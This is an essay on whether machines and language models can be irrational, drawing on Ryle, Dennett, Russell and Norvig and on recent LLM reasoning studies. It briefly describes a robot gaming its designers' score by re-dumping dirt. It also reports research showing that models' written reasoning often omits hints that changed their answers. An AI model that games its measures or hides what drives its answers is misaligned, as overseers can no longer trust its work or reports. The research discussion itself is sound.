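Suppose engineers build a more elaborate cleaner. It marks staircases on a map, compares possible routes by giving each a score, and usually avoids the edge. One day it drives over the edge to reach a patch of dirt. An engineer reads the program and finds that it adds 10 points for the dirt and subtracts only 5 for a fall. Someone who had only watched the robot might call its decision reckless, but the engineer will say that a colleague typed the wrong number. The argument for exclusion applies her reply to every programmed robot:

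1. Unless a part fails, a programmed robot does what its makers' rules specify.
2. If a part fails, the robot is faulty.
3. If no part fails and the robot still does badly, its makers chose bad rules.
4. Therefore, a programmed robot never fails at any reasoning of its own, so it cannot be irrational.

By the same argument, the makers get the credit for the robot's successes, as Ryle credited a clock's maker when the clock kept good time. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) give a similar example in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. A manufacturer somehow knows that a clock's owner will travel from California to Australia on a certain date, and builds in a mechanism that adjusts the hands at the right moment. Russell and Norvig remark that the intelligence seems to belong to the clock's designer.

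People often argue that a robot "only does what its programmers told it to do". They may mean that prior causes determine its behaviour, that it follows rules, or that the reasons for what it does are its makers' reasons. These are separate objections, and human beings are also subject to causes, follow rules and learn from others.

### Does it matter that the robot's behaviour is determined?

If a thing cannot be irrational when physical causes determine what it does, then the horoscope reader may not be irrational either, since her brain presumably obeys the laws of physics too. *Tropism and Equivocation* quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's statement of the worry that once we have an entirely mechanistic explanation of a human movement, any explanation by purposes seems "otiose", or superfluous. Nerves and muscles would explain why the reader's finger pressed the button that moved her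 savings, and saying that she trusted the column would add nothing to the explanation.

Dennett makes a helpful comparison in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*. A man learns that his account is overdrawn and wonders what kind of container the bank uses to store his "anti-cash". There is no such substance, and a statement of his balance just sums up what the bank is disposed to do, such as which payments it will honour and what it will charge him. The bank's machinery produces this behaviour, but a complete description of the machinery would not disprove that he is overdrawn.

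Dennett warns that minds are more complicated than banks, and he thinks Ryle was too confident that discoveries about the brain would do little to help answer Ryle's questions. Still, the bank example shows that a mechanical explanation of something need not rule out another true description of it. The horoscope reader can have a brain that obeys physical laws and also trust a worthless column.

Removing the determinism would not bring the robot any closer to making a decision, either. Turing recommended including a random element in learning machines because a random search sometimes finds a solution faster than a systematic one. But a vacuum cleaner that in effect tossed a coin at the top of the stairs would only be harder to predict.

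### Does it matter that the robot follows rules?

Turing discusses an argument that people cannot be machines because no set of rules tells them what to do in every situation. He agrees that nobody could write such a set. A driver may know to stop at a red light and go at a green one, but not what to do if a fault makes both appear together. He replies that this doesn't show that people are not machines, and he suspects that the argument confuses rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. "Stop if you see red lights" is a rule of conduct, which a person can be conscious of and act on. "If you pinch him he will squeak" is a law of behaviour, which describes what a person's body will do whether or not he has heard of the law.

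We have not found complete laws of human behaviour, but they may still exist. To show how hard such laws can be to find, Turing set up a small program on the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for a new number.

For the robot, the stair rule is more like a law of behaviour than a rule of conduct. Its programmer understands the rule as an instruction, but the robot cannot consider whether the rule suits the situation or make an exception. The driver who sees red and green together can ask what traffic lights are for and decide that stopping is safest. The driver therefore follows rules in a fuller sense than the robot does, so following rules is not what excludes the robot.

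A program of explicit rules can produce behaviour that is flexible at a higher level. Turing imagines a machine with a complete system of logical inference built in. When its teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with the stored statement that everything the teacher says is true, and derives an instruction that makes it start work. The rules of logic permit a very large number of steps at every stage, and Turing observes that the choice among them separates a brilliant reasoner from a "footling" one, although neither reasons fallaciously. Such a machine could carry out its program perfectly and still approach a problem stupidly, just as a person's nerve cells can work normally while she reasons badly.

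### Whose reasons are they?

The objection that the robot's reasons belong to its makers has a long history. In 1842 Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever we know how to order it to do.

Turing replies, agreeing with Douglas Hartree, who had quoted Lovelace's remark in 1949, that it does not rule out a machine that thinks for itself. Lovelace had no evidence of one. Turing adds that, with enough speed and storage, the Analytical Engine could have imitated any machine of the same general type, including one that originated things, if such a machine is possible. He also asks who can be certain that his own original work did not grow from a seed that his teachers planted. He says machines often surprise him, usually because he has worked out too hastily what they will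 do. He thinks people who deny that machines can surprise us are assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences.

The reply about surprise is the weakest reply to the argument for exclusion. The programmer will probably be surprised when her cleaning robot falls downstairs, but she still wrote the bad rule that made it fall.

The reply about teaching is better. The horoscope reader may have learned from her father that fortune favours the bold, and at school how to check a prediction against a record. We still attribute her beliefs and reasoning to her, not to her father or teacher. She can apply both lessons to questions that neither her father nor her teacher considered, and she can use what she learned at school to reject her father's saying. The vacuum cleaner can only run its charging rule and its stair rule, and cannot use one to assess the other.

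Insect behavior suggests that having a designer is not the real obstacle to calling a robot irrational. Russell and Norvig describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug the entrance to its nest. If someone removes the ball while the beetle is carrying it, the beetle still goes through the motions of plugging the hole. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* adds the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to its burrow and checks inside before pulling it in. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks again, and it will repeat this dozens of times.

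Natural selection produced these routines and has no reasons, so the beetle's behaviour cannot express a designer's reasons. Yet the beetle seems no more irrational than the vacuum cleaner. Neither can use what happens to it to correct its routine. Russell and Norvig would say that both lack autonomy, which a system has to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. The argument for exclusion has the right conclusion about the vacuum cleaner but the wrong reason for it. The cleaner is non-rational because it cannot correct its rules, regardless of who wrote them.

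### Explaining a machine by its design or by its goals

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do, which correspond to the three descriptions of the fall. From the physical stance, one predicts its behaviour from its physical condition and the laws of nature, as a repairman does when he finds a jammed detector. From the design stance, one assumes every part will work as designed and predicts the result from the program. From the intentional stance, one ascribes information and goals to the system and expects it to do whatever would be most reasonable given both.

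Dennett's main example is a chess computer. He wrote that the best ones had already become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance. An opponent did better to work out the best move and expect the computer to make it. Dennett thought that worrying about whether the computer really has beliefs was misplaced, because the predictions are the same whatever we call the information it uses. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can use different stances to play against a computer, redesign it and repair it.

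On this account, we first assume that a system is rational, then lower our opinion if its performance reveals flaws. Dennett says we treat chess computers and new acquaintances alike in this way. If an acquaintance does something odd, we first suppose that she hadn't heard something or wanted something else. Only when such explanations keep failing do we fall back on a kind of design stance, as we occasionally do with people who are insane. Even with people, then, looking for the cause of a bad decision can lead us to a flaw in how they work, so an engineer who finds the wrong number in the elaborate cleaner's program has not shown that the cleaner made no decision.

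However, being able to describe a machine as making decisions is not enough to show that it makes them. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett considers a thermostat that closes a switch because, supposedly, it perceives that the room is below 65 degrees and wants it to be at 65. One simple mechanism can explain every such case, so mentioning a want adds nothing. An animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just these cases. We see what they have in common only when we say that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide it. Bennett's unity condition requires that attributions of beliefs and wants unify cases in this way.

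Like the thermostat, the simple cleaner fails the unity condition because the link from the detector to the reverse gear explains every stop at the stairs. The elaborate cleaner comes closer to meeting it, since the staircase on its map may lead it to slow down, take a detour or put off cleaning the landing. Even so, its rationality would be narrow. Dennett himself called the chess computer's rationality "pinched and artificial" because the machine only plays chess.

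Bennett's condition is also more useful here than Dennett's practical test. Dennett says a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict its behaviour. An opponent may need the intentional stance to predict a chess program, while an engineer with unlimited time could predict its moves from the code. It would be strange if this difference between the opponent and the engineer decided whether the program had a power of reason.

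### The engineer's rational agent

AI researchers use "rational agent" for something that may have no such power. In their textbooks, an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it. *Agent Design Space* says that agents range in complexity from thermostats to companies. A rational agent chooses the action with the highest expected score, given its evidence and built-in knowledge, on a performance measure that someone, usually the designer, has chosen. In symbols,

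expected score of action a = Σ P(outcome | evidence, a) × score(outcome),

which means that one multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results.

Suppose the vacuum cleaner's detector receives almost no reflected light. There may be a staircase ahead, or a black rug, which also reflects very little. The designer gives 10 points for cleaning a rug, −200 for a fall and 0 for turning back.

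| Probability of a staircase | Expected score of driving on | Expected score of turning back | Rational action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 × 10 + 0.10 × (−200) = −11 | 0 | Turn back |
| 2% | 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × (−200) = 5.8 | 0 | Drive on |

A robot that drives on whenever the probability of falling is 2 per cent will fall about once in fifty such cases. Its choice to drive on is still rational in this sense, even when it falls, because the definition concerns expected rather than actual success. Russell and Norvig similarly argue that a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend, and is killed by a cargo door falling off a passing airliner, is unlucky but not irrational.

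A device can meet this definition without calculating anything. The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* describes a cleaner in a world of two squares. The cleaner sucks up the dirt if its square is dirty and otherwise moves to the other square. It scores one point for every clean square at each of 1,000 moments, and clean squares stay clean. According to the textbook, no other agent has a higher expected score in these conditions, so the cleaner is rational.

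But Russell and Norvig also say that the same cleaner would be irrational if it lost a point for every move. Once both squares were clean, it would keep moving back and forth, earning two points and losing one each time, while a cleaner that stayed still would keep both points. The device is the same in both cases. "Irrational" here means only "suboptimal", or worse than some available alternative on the chosen measure. A clock can be rational in the same sense. Russell and Norvig say that a clock still showing Californian time in Australia is acting rationally, because it cannot detect the journey.

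A machine can be rational by its designers' measure of performance without representing that measure. If designers score a cleaning robot by how much dirt it picks up, it can score highest by emptying its bag on the floor and cleaning up the same dirt again. The robot would be rational by that measure, which the designers were foolish to choose.

This engineering sense of "rational" resembles the evaluative sense, but it doesn't require the capacity for reason. Russell and Subramanian say in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that what counts in the first instance is what an agent does, "not necessarily what it thinks, or even whether it thinks at all". Molina (2026) gives a similar account of acting rationally in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, and sees a practical advantage in judging systems by their observed behaviour, since this avoids poorly understood questions about the human mind.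 This is a sensible policy for engineers, but if they call a vacuum cleaner irrational in this sense, they don't mean that it has misused a capacity for reason.

### When there is no time to calculate

Working out the best action takes time, so no real agent can always choose it at once in a complicated environment. Russell and Subramanian mention chess programs that would find the right move in the end, but might take 10⁵⁰ times too long. They propose a different standard, bounded optimality. An agent is bounded-optimal if it runs the best program for its particular machine and environment. If L is the set of programs that machine M can run, and V(l, M, E) is the expected score of program l on that machine in environment E, then

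best program = the l in L with the highest V(l, M, E).

Suppose the vacuum cleaner moves at 30 centimetres a second and detects an edge 6 centimetres ahead, so it has 0.2 seconds to stop. One program always distinguishes stairs from black rugs but takes half a second, which is too slow to prevent a fall. Another takes a twentieth of a second but sometimes mistakes a rug for a staircase. If these are the only programs the robot can run, the quick one is probably better. A robot running it does worse than it might have when it turns back from a harmless rug, but it may still be bounded-optimal.

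Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs because designers control programs. If a robot falls short of the standard, its designers could have chosen a better program for the same machine. Calling the robot irrational by this standard therefore means that its design is suboptimal, which someone who accepts the argument for exclusion can also accept.

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, found no single definition of a rational agent in the field. They report that AI researchers call an action irrational if it does not maximise expected utility, which is the expected score on a measure of how good the outcomes are. Philosophers, they add, call beliefs or actions irrational if they are unjustified or inconsistent.

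The survey includes many cases in which supposedly irrational behaviour is the best policy. In reinforcement learning, for example, a program learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Programmers often make it choose at random in, say, one move out of twenty, and otherwise choose whatever has worked best so far. The random moves usually score worse, but they may lead to something better that the program would otherwise never have tried. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi put "irrational" in quotation marks for cases like this and advise readers to treat the term with caution.

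They also distinguish irrational behaviour from behaviour that only looks irrational because the observer has misunderstood the goal. A robot cleaner that keeps circling an empty room may seem irrational to its owner, but it may be making a map.

### When nobody wrote the rule

The argument for exclusion shows that the simple cleaner is non-rational, but not that every machine with an explicit program is. Programmers can write general methods of inference without choosing the conclusions. A chess programmer, for example, may lose to her own program through moves she did not pick. If a machine of this kind could notice and correct its own bad inferences on a wide range of subjects, it would be odd to blame its makers for every lapse, since we do not blame schools for every mistake their former pupils make.

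Learning from data raises a further difficulty for the argument, because the makers may not have written the relevant rule. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi observe that human biases enter a rule-based system through the rules people give it, and a learning system through the human data it learns from. Suppose the makers of a new cleaner leave out the stair rule and instead train it on recordings from thousands of homes until it reliably stops at edges. It then drives down a white marble staircase. The detector works, and no line of code contains a mistake about marble. The makers did not choose this response, though they may have chosen their recordings badly.

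Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher would often be "very largely ignorant" of what was going on inside it, although the teacher might still predict some of its behaviour. He thought this made it strange to say that a machine can only do what we know how to order it to do. He also expected learning machines to be fallible without anyone programming them to make mistakes, because learned processes do not produce completely certain results.

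But learning does not by itself give a machine a power of reason. In the simplest of Turing's learning machines, a punishment signal makes the preceding events less likely to happen again, and a reward signal makes them more likely. A cleaner trained this way could learn a response to edges as rigid as any written rule. If its makers stopped the training before they sold it, it could go down the same marble staircase every day, much as the sphex wasp keeps checking its burrow. Nobody wrote the rule, which removes one reason for calling the cleaner non-rational, but it could still have learned only a habit.

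## Do today's language models have the capacity, or only rational-looking output?

Like the cleaner trained on recordings, a language model learned its responses without anyone writing them out as rules, but its responses are far more varied. It can argue against a horoscope, work out 7 × 8 from the fact that seven sevens are 49, and explain to a child why 54 is wrong. It might do this by reasoning, or it might only reproduce the form of the reasoning in the text it learned from. Researchers who call such models irrational often leave it unclear which they believe.

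### Calling a language model irrational

Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024), in *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, gave seven models twelve problems from the psychology of reasoning, including the selection task and the Linda problem, and repeated each problem ten times per model. GPT-4 did best, reaching the right answer by sound reasoning 69.2% of the time, while the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 answered wrongly 77.5% of the time. Most of the wrong answers were not the ones people typically give, and the same model often solved a problem in one run and failed it in the next. Newer models have replaced all seven, so the scores are out of date, but the conclusion that the models are irrational in a different way from people still raises a difficulty.

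Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi call an agent rational if it reasons according to the rules of logic and probability, and irrational if it does not. This could mean that an irrational model reasons but breaks the rules, in which case they have granted that the models have the capacity for reason, because a thing must be able to reason in order to reason badly. Or it could mean only that the model's answers differ from the ones the rules require. A calculator with a damaged circuit would then be irrational too, and the results would not show whether the models reason at all. Anyone who says that language models are irrational and also that they merely imitate reasoning must be using "irrational" in the second sense.

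In their survey of the field, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi nearly adopt the weaker sense. They write that language models appear irrational because people judge them by measures that differ from the models' training goals. If a model has learned only to predict text, and people usually get the Linda problem wrong, a wrong answer may be a good prediction. This explanation suits older models better than recent ones, because developers now also reinforce correct answers in mathematics and programming. On those problems, the training goal largely matches the standard of correctness.

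Correct answers are ambiguous as well, because a model's training data may have included a famous problem and its solution. People do better on clearer versions of the selection task, the Monty Hall problem and a problem about medical tests. Most of the models improved only on the last, and Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi suspect that the classic versions were already in the training data. We therefore need evidence that does not depend on one famous question, and a way to tell which failures matter.

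### Performance errors in machines

The distinction between competence and performance applies to machines as well as people. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) argues that psychologists studying people recognize that someone may answer well without competence or badly despite having it, whereas researchers studying language models warn about the first possibility but hardly ever the second.

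Language models do not get tired or anxious, but other things can interfere with their answers. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the well-known difficulty models have had counting the r's in "strawberry". A model receives text in fragments that usually contain several letters, so this task tests its access to spelling as well as its ability to count. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model not yet trained to follow instructions. It may be unable to answer a question about someone's false belief in the required format, yet the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers may show that it can tell which is right.

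Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, used more and less demanding methods to test the same abilities in language models, including reasoning by analogy and judging whether sentences are grammatical. The models scored lower with the more demanding methods, and the difference was largest for small models with little training data.

Some failures have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 300 pencil-and-paper logic puzzles. At the highest reasoning setting, 35% of the requests failed before any answer came back, because of timeouts and other technical errors. Counting these as wrong answers would mistake technical failures for failures of reasoning.

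*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) suggests that if we ignore people's slips when we judge their competence, we should in fairness be ready to ignore similar slips by machines, or else count both. But a defender of language models could abuse this by calling every failure a performance error, as Flew's chauvinist protects his view of Scotsmen. As in the human experiments, we can test such a claim by changing the condition blamed for the failure, such as the format, the length of the answer or a lack of memory.

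### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) set off the best-known dispute of this kind. The Apple researchers tested models that write out long intermediate steps, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four puzzles that they could make harder without changing the rules.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. She may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, she moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the n − 1 disks on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has

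moves = 2ⁿ − 1.

The Tower of Hanoi puzzle takes at least 31 moves with five disks, 255 with eight and 1,023 with ten. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved it with five disks. The models began to fail badly at seven or eight, and with more disks their accuracy fell almost to zero. Near that point they also wrote fewer intermediate steps, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle did not help.

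Their success also varied oddly between puzzles. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents must cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With three pairs the solution takes only 11 moves, yet Claude 3.7 Sonnet usually went wrong after about four. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that solutions to larger versions are rare on the web, so the model's training data may have included few of them. If so, this is a reason to think the model learned particular solutions rather than a general method.

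In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiments. Lawsen credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. One objection was that the models ran out of room to write out their solutions. Lawsen estimates that each move takes about 10 tokens, the word fragments that a model produces. A solution for 12 disks takes 4,095 moves, or about 41,000 tokens, which fits within a limit of 64,000, but a solution for 13 disks exceeds it at about 82,000.

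However, Lawsen admits that the models failed well before they reached this limit, and suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short. One model did write that it would not list the remaining moves. Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move usually came early, for example at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Stopping early cannot explain an illegal move that the model had already written down. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks.

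Lawsen's objection to River Crossing was stronger. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but Shojaee and colleagues had marked the models wrong for not solving it. They dropped these cases too, and pointed out that the models mostly failed from three pairs onwards.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To avoid long answers in the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time. The model still began to fail at about eight disks, so output limits do not fully explain the failures.

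In River Crossing, Gemini solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs when the boat held four people. The 100-pair puzzle is long but simple, because two pairs can cross together, one pair can bring the boat back for the next, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which allow far fewer solutions. But it had little trouble when the boat held two, the kind of small puzzle that had defeated Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude's failure had seemed to show a general limit of reasoning models, but the result did not hold for Gemini, a model from the same year.

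### Knowing the method and carrying it out

The models might have known how to solve the Tower of Hanoi but failed to carry out the method over hundreds of moves. A small error rate can ruin a long solution. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will complete the 31 moves for five disks about 73% of the time, the 255 moves for eight disks only about 8% of the time, and the 1,023 moves for ten disks almost never.

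Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this explanation by removing the need for a plan. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without writing intermediate steps, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs, although it clearly knew how to add the next number.

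If p is the chance of getting each step right, and errors are independent, the number of steps H that a model completes without error half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

At 99% accuracy per step, H is about 69 steps, and at 99.9% it is about 693. A model that is only slightly more accurate on single steps may therefore complete a task ten times as long. GPT-5, which writes out intermediate steps, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one turn, while Claude 4 Sonnet carried out 432.

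Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different account of how the errors build up. When a model produces the next token, it uses a mechanism called attention to pick out the relevant parts of the text so far. Raju and Netrapalli suppose that attention is always slightly inaccurate, that the inaccuracies add up as the task gets longer, and that the model produces a wrong token once their total passes a threshold. Their formula is

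accuracy = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2),

where c is the length of the task, r is a rate of noise, and q is roughly the number of ways in which the output can go wrong. The symbols γ and Γ stand for two standard mathematical functions. If q is 2, the formula reduces to 1 − e^(−1/(rc²)). Taking r = 0.0001 as an illustration gives these values:

| Length of task | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | almost 100% |
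| 50 | 98% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 200 | 22% |
| 400 | 6% |

The same small inaccuracy affects the model's results at every length, though someone who tested only lengths 50 and 400 might say that its reasoning had collapsed. Raju and Netrapalli compared the formula with the results of about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks and three models. It usually fitted well, but it failed completely in one case. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models.

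These findings also change the significance of Apple's most striking result, that giving the models the method did not help them. Shojaee and colleagues took this as a sign that the models have trouble following logical steps. But if a model already knows the method and makes mistakes in carrying it out, telling it the method should make no difference. Breaking the work into separate steps should help, and *LEAD* (2026) reports that it does. On the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers, isolating each step improved reliability more than just shortening the text the model had to keep track of.

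Some evidence still supports Apple's case. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes went wrong before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got past move 100 with ten. A model that applied one method with a constant error rate would not tend to fail sooner in the longer puzzle. Newer models still have some of these limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles and to models such as GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and attributes collapse in the Tower of Hanoi to losing track of the puzzle's state.

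The best conclusion is that the models of 2025 had an unreliable grasp of long procedures. This is a limitation, but people have a similar one. Few of us could recite 255 moves of the Tower of Hanoi without a mistake, and we would not conclude from this that we cannot reason.

### Do the models correct their mistakes?

The first sign of an intelligent capacity that one can draw from Ryle is the ability to notice a mistake and go back, as a person can after losing count in a long puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues looked for this in the intermediate steps that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote. In moderately hard puzzles, the model often tried several wrong solutions before it found the right one, which looks like correction. In easy puzzles, it tended to find the right solution early and then explore wrong ones. In the hardest puzzles, it often stuck to an early wrong answer until it had used up its token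 allowance.

Sinha and colleagues tested models that answered without intermediate steps, altering the record of each model's previous answers so that it contained more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes the record contained, the more often the model got the next step wrong. Larger models were no better in this respect. People usually improve with practice, but these models apparently continued the pattern of their past errors.

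Models that wrote out their reasoning did not show this effect. The result about the simpler models is therefore a poor guide to current systems, most of which can reason in this way. Still, a model can be unaffected by an earlier mistake without having noticed it, much as someone can add the next number correctly to a wrong total. To show the first sign clearly, the model would have to find the mistake and correct it.

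Whether a model recovers from a mistake can also depend on the procedure it is run with. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) reports that agents rarely recovered from an early mistake when they chose each action by reasoning only about the next step, even in completely predictable environments. They recovered much more often when a procedure made them compare the later consequences of each choice.

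Ryle's last sign is the ability to criticise other people. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had two copies of Gemini take turns at the Tower of Hanoi, which gave each a chance to catch the other's mistakes, but the pair did worse than one copy working in short stages. They were already struggling with four disks. Usually they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

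### New problems

A model that has seen thousands of solutions to a puzzle may solve the next one from memory. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, avoided this by generating problems at random. Their task is like working out how a lamp is wired. The lamp depends on a hidden list of conditions, such as "switches 2, 5 and 9 are all on". Only some are active in each trial, and the lamp lights if an odd number of the active conditions are met. The model receives the first few conditions and the results of some trials, and has to find the next condition. It must therefore work out what the known conditions contribute to each result and cancel their effect.

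The model has all the information it needs, an ordinary computer program can find the answer quickly, and a guess is very unlikely to be right. Models could find the next condition when they had few earlier ones to take into account, but their success collapsed as the number of earlier conditions grew. Smaller models failed with fewer earlier conditions than the most advanced ones did. When the models could write and run programs, the collapse largely disappeared, even for the small models.

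ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of simple grid games without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, people can solve all of the games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in July 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher, and in its more favourable set-up it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Anyone who took the earlier scores as evidence that language models cannot cope with unfamiliar problems would have to reconsider.

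Astra also improved on methods that had already worked, which is another of Ryle's signs. In one test, ARC Prize let it write and run code while it played. For a maze game, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and guard movements. It wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened in the game. This range of behaviour is hard to explain as a collection of fixed responses, although every task was a game with definite rules.

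### Discredited evidence and conflicting preferences

The chimpanzees that saw a stone no longer had a reason to think that a rattling box contained food. Astra's games test something easier, because a player who guesses a rule wrongly soon gets direct evidence against it when the game does something the rule excludes. In a closer parallel, researchers would give a model a clue, let it answer, and then discredit the clue without supporting any other answer. In other trials, they would make a similar remark that left the clue intact, as the leaf did for the chimpanzees. If the model changed its answer equally often in both cases, it might be responding merely to someone commenting on its answer.

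On some accounts, rationality also requires consistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has preferences that fit no single ranking. In 2025 Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. They found that more capable models' choices came closer to fitting a single ranking.

Consistency of this kind is weak evidence of a capacity for reason, since a thermostat's "choices" are consistent too. Inconsistency is not decisive either, because the software around a language model usually selects tokens partly at random, so the model can choose tea in one run and coffee in another when asked the same question. One would need to know whether the model, when shown two conflicting choices, can identify the conflict and resolve it in a way that lasts.

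### Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Many models now write out an argument before they answer. This clearly helps them on some tasks, though the argument may not be a record of why they gave the answer. In *Think Fast* (2026), the best models could reliably follow only five or six links in a chain of connected facts when they had to answer at once. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning setting as with no reasoning. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could not manage even four steps when it answered directly, while its reasoning version, R1, could carry out more than 100.

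These results show that the answers depend on the written steps, but the steps may still leave out something that changed the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in about 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

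Sometimes a model's answer does not follow from its reasoning. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi gave Google's Bard a version of the selection task about stamps on letters. Bard correctly explained why one had to turn over both the third and fourth letters, but its answer named only the fourth. Overall, Bard gave a wrong answer after correct reasoning 13.3% of the time and a right answer after faulty reasoning 23.3% of the time.

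This matters because acting for a reason takes more than being able to state one. Ryle's soldier counts as obeying the sergeant because he would have acted differently under a different order. If a model argues from the laws of physics but would have given the same answer without them, it did not give the answer for the reasons it stated, and its argument is like the horoscope reader's excuse that the column has a new author.

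However, a misleading explanation does not show that the model had no reason for its answer. A professor's opinion is some evidence that an answer is right, so a model that follows the hint may be responding to a reason that it leaves out of its explanation, as people also do. As with the chimpanzees, changing the evidence and checking whether the answers change as they should is a better test than relying on the model's own account. A model passes this test on a running total whenever a different number leads it to a correspondingly different sum, because its answer then depends on a reason, though a very simple one.

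### Is it the network or the whole system that reasons?

The studies of tools and written steps make it unclear whether we are crediting a capacity to the trained network, to the network with a particular prompt, or to a larger system that also includes memory and tools. The choice can matter a lot. In September 2026, for example, ARC Prize reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 for the same model, GPT-6 Astra.

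The difference came from the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses the record when it gets too long. The two best scores came from different settings for how much the model reasons, but the gap appears at every setting.

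| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had noticed a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest part of the record once it exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own results with Astra support OpenAI's explanation.

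Suppose a woman forgot all her reasoning after each move of a game and had only a few brief notes. She would probably play badly, but we would not conclude that she was unable to reason about the game. If she played almost perfectly once she could remember, we would blame her earlier failures on her memory. By the same test, most of Astra's failures in the Standard harness look like performance errors. The Provider Adapter preserved ideas the network had produced and added none of its own about the games.

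ARC Prize still has good reasons to report the lower score. It thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, and using the same simple harness for every model makes it easier to compare models from different companies. The lower score also measures a separate ability, picking out what will matter later and writing it down.

Tools are a harder case than memory because a tool can do part of the task. Lawsen asked several models to write a short program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. Lawsen reports very high accuracy but admits that the trials were too few for a firm result. Shojaee and colleagues reply that programs for this puzzle probably appear in the training data, so writing one shows little. They also compare the use of tools to the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's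 story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. They add that a student who gets her integrals from a computer has not shown that she understands calculus.

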